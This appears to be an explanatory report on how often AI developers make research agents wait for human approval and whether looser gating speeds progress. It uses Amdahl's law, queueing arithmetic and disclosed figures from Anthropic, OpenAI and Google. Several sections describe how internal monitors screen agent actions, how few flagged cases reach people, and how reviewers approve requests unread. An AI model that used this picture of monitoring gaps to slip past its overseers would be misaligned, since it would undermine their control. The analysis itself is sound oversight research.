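# Whether AI developers that let agents run their own research can pull ahead of rivals that review each step

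## The research process inside an AI developer and where people approve the work

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now use those models for part of the work of building the next ones. They do this with research agents, which are AI systems that write and run code, launch experiments and act on the results over many steps. Anyone using such an agent has to decide how often it must wait for a person. Human gating refers to the points where a person must approve the agent's work before it can continue or take effect.

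Two developers with the same model, the same computing power and equally good staff could supervise their agents differently. One might require a person to approve each step, while the other gives the agent a goal and reviews the results. It is not obvious whether the second developer would end up with better models sooner, let alone by how much. Waiting for approval takes time, but a person who stops a badly planned experiment on its first morning frees the chips it would have occupied for the rest of the week, and an uncaught mistake can cause a longer delay than the wait would have.

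### What the agents are supposed to improve

The agents do this work under internal deployment, which means a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not it has released the model. Outsiders see little of this work. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that almost all evidence on the automation of AI research comes from what companies choose to disclose, and that their disclosures are patchy. Most descriptions of how developers supervise their agents therefore come from the developers themselves.

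Uplift and algorithmic efficiency are easy to confuse. Uplift is how many times more research output people produce with AI than they would without it. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power (compute) needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If reaching some level took 100 units of compute with last year's methods and takes 25 with this year's, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has attributed roughly that gain each year to a single developer's human-driven research. Ball traces the gain to many small and medium improvements in model architecture, training data and training software.

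More output may not bring proportionally more efficiency. Ball considers how a tenfold increase in researchers might change the fourfold yearly gain. He thinks the gain is unlikely to grow tenfold as well. It could double, or rise by only a fifth, because the human researchers may already have been finding most of what was practical to find. These are illustrations rather than estimates, but such a wide range is a good reason not to read an uplift figure as a rate of progress.

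AI developers use compute for three things. Training compute goes into the final training of a model, experiment compute into the trial runs that test ideas beforehand, and inference compute into running finished models, including the agents that do the research. An agent that never has to wait for approval uses inference compute to run and experiment compute for every trial it launches. If the two imagined developers have already filled their chips with experiments, neither can run more by loosening its approval requirements.

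### One improvement, from idea to trained model

*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, breaks AI research and development into more than sixty tasks in six phases. (O*NET is the US database that describes about 1,000 occupations task by task.) OpenAI later used the same scheme to classify what its own agents do, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the phases as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch AI compiled the tasks from earlier literature and brainstorming and calls the list a first attempt. Epoch AI also concedes that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like present human research.

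For example, a researcher might suspect that a model would learn faster if its training data contained fewer near-identical documents.

Someone must first decide that this suspicion deserves time and chips ahead of fifty others. An agent can suggest and rank ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Yet people still make the choice. OpenAI reports that its staff set the research priorities and that high-level planning remains a minimal share of what its coding agents write. Ball suggests this phase may stay human longer than the rest because dividing scarce compute among projects is a matter of bureaucracy and internal politics, which he expects to be much harder to automate than coding.

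The design stage turns the suspicion into a plan that sets how similar two documents must be before one is removed, how large the test models should be, and which scores would count as success. Until recently a person wrote that plan, but by 2026 an agent could draft it from a loosely worded request. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's report on its own use of Claude, says that in engineering, people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method.

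In the build phase, the agent writes the filter and the code for the comparison, and produces the cleaned dataset. The engineer directs the agent, reads the result and asks for changes. Agents took over this phase earlier and more completely than the others.

Then the experiment has to run. In the simplest version, the agent trains one small model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, and repeats the comparison at a larger size if the gain holds. Epoch AI divides this phase into monitoring runs, maintaining the hardware and keeping the models that serve users stable. Much of this work is repair. In one case that Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the incident. The agent tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging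 flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days. This is a single case that the company chose to publish, and Chan and colleagues, writing a few months earlier, found only limited data on how well AI systems monitor and troubleshoot training runs.

When the results arrive, an agent can plot them and look for patterns across runs. A person judges whether to believe them, since the filter may have helped or may have happened to remove material that the test did not cover. Anthropic says people are still better at judging which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

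The last phase is communication. An agent can write up the finding, and a person uses the write-up to decide whether to apply the filter to the data for the next core training run. OpenAI reserves decisions to scale, pause or deploy a system for people. Epoch AI suggests that some of this phase could disappear, since agents that share results in other ways may not need a memo with key takeaways.

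The improvement reaches a model only after all these steps. OpenAI stresses in its description of the process that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. A wait at any step can also hold it up.

### Four degrees of human gating

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI systems do. At level 3, the AI does large chunks under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. At level 5, it does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic applied the scale to its own research in September 2026 and said publicly that none of the work it measured had reached level 5. The scale measures who does the work, which is related to gating but distinct from it, because an agent may do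 nearly all of a task and still need permission at every step.

Under the strictest form of review, a person approves each action before the agent takes it. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's 2026 account of in-house research describes work done this way, and OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once, which would be hard to do if they had to approve every action. The nearest evidence concerns users in general of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that the median stretch of work without human intervention lasts about 45 seconds, while the longest stretches nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, to more than 45 minutes. But a short stretch may only mean a small task, so the median doesn't show how many users approve each action.

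A looser rule lets the agent work undisturbed and has a person review each finished piece. Software engineers have long reviewed one another's code this way, and Anthropic's engineers direct and review code that Claude has written. An automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they enter the shared codebase. Anthropic says the human part of this review has become a bottleneck. The review controls what enters the codebase but not what the agent does before then, and the agent may have run a dozen experiments with the code by the time anyone reads it.

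In review by exception, people look only at a sample of the work or at cases that a filter flags. Mint describes such a system at Anthropic. An automatic monitor checks every action by agents on the company's most-used internal platform before it takes effect, usually within seconds, and blocks a tiny fraction. A separate program reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Anthropic built the monitoring to catch threats and worrying behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. Nothing in that purpose would make it stop an agent that spent a week on a worthless experiment, so the system checks for safety and hardly at all for the quality of the research.

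Finally, people may set only the goal. The best-documented case is a project Anthropic published in April 2026 on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers chose the problem and the scoring rubric. Agents proposed the hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared findings with other agents working in parallel. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours of work. But the method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and most research questions do not come with such a clear way to score progress.

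Anthropic appears under three of these four headings. Unlike the two imagined developers, every real company mixes degrees of review, with loose rules for small experiments and strict ones for releases. Rivals differ in where they draw the boundaries.

An approval gate also does not guarantee oversight. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. Someone who approves forty requests an hour without following any of them slows the work without exercising that control. People can also steer an agent without a gate by watching it and stepping in when it goes wrong, as OpenAI's researchers often do on longer tasks.

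### Absolute and relative speed

Most public discussion of research agents concerns absolute acceleration, meaning faster progress by everyone. Chan and colleagues, for instance, worry that institutions may not adapt in time, a concern that hardly depends on which company leads. Whether one developer can pull ahead of another depends on differential acceleration, a rise in one developer's rate of progress relative to its rivals' rates.

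Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another and agents then double the pace of both. The gap in capability stays the same, but the follower now needs only three months to reach the leader's current position, so the lead has shrunk in calendar time. If only the leader's pace doubles, its lead grows each year by a year's worth of progress at the old rate.

The advantage of loose gating is the extra speed it gives a developer over strict gating. Suppose agents double a developer's pace when they wait for approval and raise it to 2.2 times its original level when they don't. The loosely gated developer has more than doubled its speed, but it is only 10% faster than its strictly gated rival. Published uplift figures are of little direct help in measuring this advantage because they generally compare work with AI to work without it. When Anthropic polled its research staff in March 2026,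 it asked them to compare their output with its Mythos Preview model to what they would have produced without any AI model. Comparing the same agents under strict and loose gating would show how large the advantage is.

Developers think about their position relative to rivals. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company alone would mostly change who the front-runner is, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. This argument obviously serves a company that intends to keep going, but it also describes a real pressure. A developer that believes its rivals have dropped a check has a reason to drop its own, whether or not the check was slowing it down much.

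### From code suggestions to agents that delegate

The choice between these rules is recent. In interviews for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), researchers described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which they form hypotheses quickly and spend most of their time on implementation. They all expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, while people continued to form hypotheses and analyse results. Two years later, they seem to have been right that people would still choose the problems, but to have underestimated how far much of the other work would be automated.

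At the time of those interviews, a researcher would ask a chatbot for a short piece of code and copy the answer into a text editor. During 2025, coding agents began to write and edit whole files and run the code themselves. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, agents at the company were handing hours of work to other agents. OpenAI had begun to count the subagents that its researchers' agents launch, along with the agents that the researchers start themselves. When researchers copied code by hand, they handled every line before it ran. Once agents could run code on their own, a developer that wanted a check at that point had to build one.

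## How much time human approval adds to an agent's work

An agent that needs approval does nothing until a person responds. How much this slows a project depends on how much of the project's time is spent waiting. A half-hour wait makes a six-minute job take six times as long, but it barely lengthens a job that takes a week.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers use a formula, Amdahl's law, to work out how much a whole job gains when one part of it gets faster:

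S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the improved part, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes. The rest of the job, 1 − p, takes as long as before, which limits S. *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) gives the example of a program that spends 75% of its time in one function. Even if that function took no time, the program would run only four times as fast.

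Amdahl (1967) argued against computers built from many processors. He estimated that about 40% of the instructions in real workloads managed data, which a machine had to do in sequence. Better design might halve that share but would probably not cut it by two-thirds. This overhead alone would limit the machine to five to seven times its sequential speed, however many processors shared the remaining work.

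In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its own organisation, with human code review as the bottleneck.

### A job of twenty steps

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent takes 6 minutes on each of 20 steps, so it works for two hours. If it waits 30 minutes for approval at every step, it also spends ten hours waiting. The second column of figures adds a 24-hour training run, which takes the same time whoever approves it.

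| Approval rule | Agent's steps only | With a 24-hour training run |
|---|---|---|
| Approval at each step | 12 hours | 36 hours |
| One approval at the end | 2.5 hours | 26.5 hours |
| No approval | 2 hours | 26 hours |

Without the training run, waiting takes up ten of the twelve hours under step-by-step approval. Removing the wait (p = 10/12, with s infinite) makes the job 6 times as fast. With the training run, p is only 10/36, and removing the same ten hours makes the job 1.38 times as fast, because the agent's steps and the training run still take 26 hours.

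Dropping the approval of each step saves nine and a half of the ten hours, and dropping the final review as well saves the remaining half hour. In the version with a training run, a developer that reviews only the finished job takes about 2% longer than one that reviews nothing.

A better model increases the advantage of working without approval, but only slightly if the job includes a training run. Suppose the model halves the time for each step to 3 minutes. Without a training run, the job then takes 11 hours with step-by-step approval and 1 hour with none, so working without approval is 11 times as fast, up from 6. The developer that reviews each step gains very little from the better model because its agent was mostly waiting for approval. With the training run included, the totals are 35 and 25 hours, so working without approval is 1.4 times as fast, almost the same as before.

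All of this assumes that reviewers find no mistakes. Suppose the 20 steps prepare the training run, and the agent makes a mistake at step 3 that any reviewer would catch. With approval at each step, the agent repeats one step and finishes in just under 37 hours. If the only review comes after the training run, the agent has to redo 18 steps and the run, and the job takes about 53 hours. If the only review comes just before the run, the job takes about 29 hours. A developer could therefore drop almost every approval and still finish later than a rival that reviews every step, if it dropped the review just before the training run.

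People who work with agents seem to want some checks along the way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end. This preference doesn't show that the participants' agents finished sooner.

### Why waits grow as agents multiply

The example treats the 30-minute wait as fixed, but in practice it depends on how many other requests the reviewers have. Queueing theory has a simple formula for the average time a request spends with them, from arrival to decision:

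average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of requests the reviewers can clear in an hour, and arrivals is the number that come in. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random moments, join a single line, and take varying amounts of time to review.

Suppose reviewers can clear 10 requests an hour, at an average of 6 minutes each. If 8 requests arrive every hour, a request takes an average of 1/(10 − 8) hours, or 30 minutes, to get through review, and 24 of those minutes are spent waiting in line. If arrivals rise by less than a fifth, to 9.5 an hour, the average total time quadruples to 1/(10 − 9.5) hours, or 2 hours.

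Queues form because requests come in clumps. Reviewers who are idle at ten o'clock can't save that time for eleven, when six agents stop at once. With plenty of spare time they soon clear the backlog, but at 9.5 requests an hour they have so little that they are often still working through one clump when the next arrives. If arrivals reach 10 an hour, the average wait grows without limit.

At 2 hours per approval, the job with 20 approvals takes 42 hours, while the job with one approval takes 4 hours. Step-by-step approval also contributes to the congestion, since each job adds 20 requests to the queue instead of one.

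A real queue of agents would eventually stop growing, because an agent sends no further requests while it waits. Instead, more and more agents would stand idle. If a developer doubled its agents without adding reviewers, the main effect would soon be a longer queue.

Office hours add to the delay, because most reviewers can't work through the night as an agent can. If the 12-hour job starts at nine in the morning and the reviewers leave at five, it finishes at about one o'clock the next afternoon, 28 hours later. With a single approval at the end, the same job finishes before lunch on the first day.

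### Hiding the wait by running many projects

A developer that reviews every step can keep an agent busy during these waits by giving it other jobs. In the 20-step example, the agent works for 6 minutes and then waits for 30, so it could rotate through six jobs and always have one ready. Each job would still take 12 hours, but the agent would finish six in that time, an average of one every two hours, which is the same rate as an agent that never waits for approval.

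But an agent that works constantly sends a request every 6 minutes, or 10 an hour, which is the most the reviewers can handle. According to the queue formula, the wait would then rise above 30 minutes. Running projects in parallel can give agents other work to do while they wait, but it doesn't reduce the time people spend reviewing.

With enough agents running, the reviewers' total hours limit how many jobs get finished. If each job needs twenty approvals of 6 minutes each, it takes two hours of review, so one reviewer working an eight-hour day can get through four jobs, whether the developer runs ten agents or a thousand. If each job instead gets a single half-hour review at the end, the same reviewer can get through sixteen. With no human review, the number of jobs depends on the supply of chips and of ideas worth testing.

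Final review adds little to the length of any one job, but it might limit the total output of a developer with hundreds of agents. That depends largely on how long a proper review takes. A reviewer who has followed none of the twenty steps may need two hours to work out what the agent did. At that rate, the reviewer can get through four jobs a day, no more than with step-by-step approval.

Parallel work also helps less when one project depends on another. If today's experiment determines what to try tomorrow, a delay in its result holds up every experiment that depends on it, and running unrelated jobs in the meantime doesn't shorten that delay.

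A reviewer may not be able to work at full capacity for eight hours. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Most said agents had lightened their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding. The sample came from social media and a paid survey panel and doesn't represent programmers in general.

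### How people supervise agents in practice

Several published figures measure how often agents stop for human approval, but few measure how long they wait. For a long time, Claude Code by default asked for permission before writing any file or running any shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that a user can't start a large task and walk away under this setting.

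A programmer who stays at the keyboard may answer each approval request in seconds. Twenty approvals of 15 seconds each add only five minutes to a two-hour job, but the programmer loses most of the two hours because the requests keep interrupting any other work.

The largest body of evidence is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's models through its API. The study timed each Claude Code turn from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The 45-second median comes from this study and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The growth at the long end was in the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. It rose steadily rather than jumping with each new model, which Anthropic takes as a sign that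 existing models could already work alone for longer than people let them. The 99.9th percentile then fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

People also loosen their approval rules with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share is above 40%. Some of this increase may only reflect users changing a default they never liked. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who have had around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. With this approach, the agent loses time only when someone thinks an interruption is necessary, rather than at every step.

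Agents cause some of the waiting. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 such stops, it most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and it asked for approval in only 11%. A developer that removed every formal approval step would still have agents waiting for answers unless it also told them to decide for themselves.

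Claude Code's users are mostly not AI researchers, so their habits are at best a rough guide to what happens inside an AI developer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and infers the user's occupation in about 70% of them. Software and related jobs form the largest group, followed by business and finance, the arts and media, management and the sciences. People in these groups may not be launching training runs at all, and a bad command on a company website carries a different kind of risk from a bad experiment on ten thousand chips.

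In the average session in that study, the user made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions about how to do it. A typical session had about four turns, and the agent took around ten actions after each instruction. It took about eight actions per turn when users kept most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when they left most of both the planning and the execution to it.

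Their responses to approval requests follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the agent's plans. With 3% of single actions rejected, the 20-step job would produce an average of 0.6 rejections over its ten hours of waiting. One rejection could still be worth the wait if it prevented a wasted training run. But the difference between the two rates suggests that people most often change what the agent does when they review its plan, which happens only once.

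A high approval rate may mean only that most requests are harmless. Anthropic suspects that many users approve requests without reading them, but it is also promoting a product that replaces those approvals. Independent evidence supports this suspicion. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the programmers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners scrutinised agents more or less closely depending on trust, the importance of the task and time pressure. Because people approve requests quickly, this kind of review may add less time than the 20-step example assumes.

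Wu and colleagues also found that the freedom people gave their agents varied more between programmers than between kinds of work. Two engineers at the same company could therefore set quite different approval requirements for their agents, whatever the company's rule.

Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. The agents were also improving over those months, so the better work may have caused the drop in interventions rather than resulted from it.

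By August 2026, Claude Code sessions inside Anthropic ran by default in auto mode, where a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) decides on each action instead of a person. Anthropic says that among its business customers, people who use this mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). This comes close to a test of similar agents under loose and strict gating, but users chose the mode themselves, and those who chose it may already have been more productive. Even if auto mode caused the whole difference, 25% is far below the sixfold gain in the 20-step example and closer to the 38% gain in the version with a training run.

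## What developers report about their own agents

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published figures on how much of their own work AI now does. Most of these figures measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent use. A few measure how well the work turned out, and for those the developers mostly used AI models as judges.

### Code written by AI

Google has put the AI-written share of its new code at 25% in October 2024, 50% in the fall of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before it released Claude Code in February 2025.

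Anthropic's leaders have also cited a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production. The broader figure may matter more for the pace of research, because a script that tests one idea may never reach production. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include auto-generated code that no person typed.

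The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much code is written in total. An AI share of 75% means four times as much code as before if programmers still write the same amount by hand, but no increase if they write only a quarter as much.

At Anthropic the total has grown a great deal. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (Anthropic also gives the eightfold figure against 2021–2025, a slightly higher baseline because output was already rising by then.)

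The two Anthropic figures seem inconsistent. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct and review code are unlikely to be writing more of it themselves than before, so much of that 20% is probably auto-generated code or work by Claude that the tracking missed.

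Anthropic itself warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, since it measures quantity rather than quality. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked out what eight times as much code could mean for research. Its simplest estimate uses the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for combining inputs:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

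Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If β is 50% and code output rises eightfold while other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. A more general family of formulas gives a range of 2.75 to 2.91. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the range falls to 2.33–2.66. All of these estimates assume that AI helps only with code, so the real gain could also be higher.

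If half of a job is coding and coding becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.78 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. If each job still needed as much code as before, as the law assumes, engineers would also merge only 1.78 times as much code. An eightfold rise in merged code means that they have taken on work that needs more code, or that AI writes more lines for the same work.

Writing more lines of code to do the same work would add nothing to research output, and METR lists verbosity among the reasons that new code may not be equivalent to old code. But Anthropic says its staff also use Claude for new work, such as exploratory tools and cleanup they had long put off. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes may be useful,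 but nobody would have spent four years on them, so they don't mean that Anthropic reached its next model four years sooner.

Code output is also rising outside the AI developers. Anthropic notes that GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, recorded roughly one billion commits (saved changes to code) in all of 2025 and was on pace for about 14 billion in 2026. These figures are totals, not commits per programmer, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's eightfold rise. But they suggest that a developer could report a very large increase in code without gaining on rivals whose programmers use similar agents.

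### Anthropic's success rates and automation index

Anthropic also measures how often Claude succeeds at what its staff ask. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate in Claude Code sessions reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judges the sessions and counts one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

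Under this definition, the success rate depends on how closely people check the work. A user who misses a mistake doesn't correct it, and the judge may then count the session as a success. If a developer relaxed its review, its measured success rate could rise even if its agents' work was no better. The mix of tasks also changes from month to month, which Anthropic says can cause short-term swings in the rate.

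In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which it calls a prototype. The index applies Epoch AI's 0-to-5 automation scale to the company's research and development. AI "collaborates" at level 3 (AL3), where people direct it closely, and "leads" at level 4 (AL4), where it does most of a task under supervision.

According to Mint, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work (levels AL3 and AL4), so it collaborated on roughly two-thirds of the total without leading it.

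When Claude "leads" research at AL4, a person still supplies the request and supervises the work, and may have chosen the problem, the budget and the measure of success. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* describes Claude as directing more than a quarter of the company's research, which can easily suggest that Claude has more control than it does.

Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. The models classify whether a person directed the work closely or only supervised it, and that rating may depend on how much of the conversation someone wrote down. Because about two-thirds of the work is at AL3, a small change in how the models rate borderline cases could change the 26% figure substantially. The rise from under 1% is probably too large to be due to rating error alone, but the exact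 figure is less certain.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), written after about eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff, gives some support to an index that has most of the work at AL3 and none at AL5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR heard that research advances mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although it saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

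Anthropic also disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives this as a figure for the company, but Mint specifies that it covers only the most-used internal platform, so the total could be higher. The automatic monitor that screens the agents' actions analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total.

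### OpenAI's agent use and its "research intern"

In its main disclosure, on September 6, 2026, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked.

OpenAI's figure measures how long its agents run. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it into 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work. One agent running day and night for each researcher would account for 24 of those hours. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, takes the figure to mean that agents produce more than three days of research output for each human day, but runtime would also rise if agents became slower or spent longer on dead ends.

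Agent use varies widely among OpenAI's researchers. The company reports that by mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI calculated both amounts at the API prices outside customers pay, so they don't show what the computing cost the company. It counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The data miss some use because the company's tools change so quickly.

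In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company's records for this measure began in January 2025, even though OpenAI had restricted some of its training that summer. The increase coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company notes that its available compute had also grown significantly, which lets researchers run more experiments with or without agents. The count also doesn't measure how many experiments were worth running, and agents make it easier to launch poor ones.

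OpenAI reports that several of its teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. Researchers apparently get more of this help from agents, which may save them a good deal of time waiting for colleagues. A developer can save that time while keeping all its approval steps.

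OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents succeeded on tasks whose outcome it could establish. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several groups, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. Agents wrote very little high-level planning, while their work on technical help and on monitoring training runs grew noticeably.

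OpenAI's best-known claim from the same disclosure is that it now has an automated "research intern", a goal it had announced the previous autumn with a deadline of September 2026. OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person a few days. It bases the claim on its own measurements.

The definition is weaker than the name might suggest, because people still choose the problem and there is no minimum success rate. A system that often fails at such tasks might still qualify. The intervention figure comes from tasks of four to eight hours, much shorter than the longest tasks in the definition. If people have to intervene in most successful tasks of that length, they probably intervene at least as often in tasks that take days. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, because "under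 human direction" allows any number of interventions.

OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research questions with less human input. OpenAI says this system would also work under human supervision.

One OpenAI figure describes a result rather than an amount of activity. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, says the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model helped improve the software that serves its models to users, which cut serving costs by 20%. Friar is OpenAI's finance chief, and the essay makes a business case for the company. It doesn't separate the model's contribution from that of the engineers who worked with it.

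### Why the figures can't rank the companies

| Developer | What it measured | Figure | Date | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | AI-written share of new code | 25%, 50%, 75% | October 2024, fall 2025, April 2026 | Google's own figures |
| Anthropic | Share of merged code by Claude | Over 80% | May 2026 | Lines traced to Claude |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Second quarter of 2026 | Count of lines |
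| Anthropic | Success on the most open-ended tasks | 76% | May 2026 | Judged by Claude |
| Anthropic, via Mint | R&D work that Claude "leads" | 26% | August 2026 | Work records rated by Anthropic's models |
| Anthropic, via Mint | Agents running at once | About 30,000 | August 2026 | Most-used internal platform only |
| OpenAI | Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | Mid-August 2026 | Agent runtime in eight-hour days |
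| OpenAI | Median agent use per researcher | Over $600 a day | Mid-August 2026 | Valued at API prices |
| OpenAI | Experiments per active experimenter | Highest since January 2025 | August 2026 | Internal records |
| OpenAI | Successful 4–8 hour tasks with an intervention | Over half | Six months before September 2026 | AI classifier |

Anthropic and OpenAI both measure their agents' success, but they define it differently. Anthropic counts a session as successful only if the agent needed no correction, whereas OpenAI also counts tasks in which a person intervened. Many of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks might therefore count as failures under Anthropic's definition. Anthropic also sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI sorts them by how long a person would take, and more open-ended tasks don't necessarily take longer.

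The code shares have a similar problem. Google's percentage covers new code across the company, which has many products besides AI models, while Anthropic's covers lines merged to production. The gap between 75% and 80% could come entirely from this difference in what they count.

Comparing the numbers of agents is harder still. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents ran all day, they would put in 90,000 eight-hour workdays every day. If 3,000 people used the platform (an invented number), that would be 30 agent-workdays per person, nearly ten times OpenAI's ratio. But OpenAI's figure covers only its research organisation, while Anthropic's includes engineering. The companies may also differ in whether they count agents that are open but idle, or agents launched by other agents. These differences could account for much of a tenfold gap, and even agents that do run for ten times as long may be repeating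 one another's work.

OpenAI and Anthropic use different parts of Epoch AI's work. OpenAI sorts what its agents write by phase of research, while Anthropic rates how far AI has automated each piece of work. OpenAI's classification could show that agents write a lot of code for monitoring experiments, but not who was in charge. Anthropic's 26% figure doesn't show which phases Claude leads. The results would be much easier to compare if both companies had the same outside raters grade the same kinds of task.

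Some of the agents' work isn't meant to make models more capable. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and about 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out. The Business Times notes that Anthropic counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally, so the true safety shares may be higher. A developer that used its agents mainly for safety research could report as many agents as a rival but improve its models' capabilities more slowly.

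The companies also have conflicting incentives when deciding what to disclose. High figures may appeal to investors. Friar's essay uses the 3.1 figure to argue that OpenAI's advantages compound, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in November 2026. But lower figures may attract less attention from regulators, and publishing details may help competitors.

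Developers don't necessarily exaggerate when they report their own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines a report that Anthropic published in August 2026. METR also saw a private version and other internal data. According to KSL, it concluded that the public version understated how much the company's research was speeding up. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

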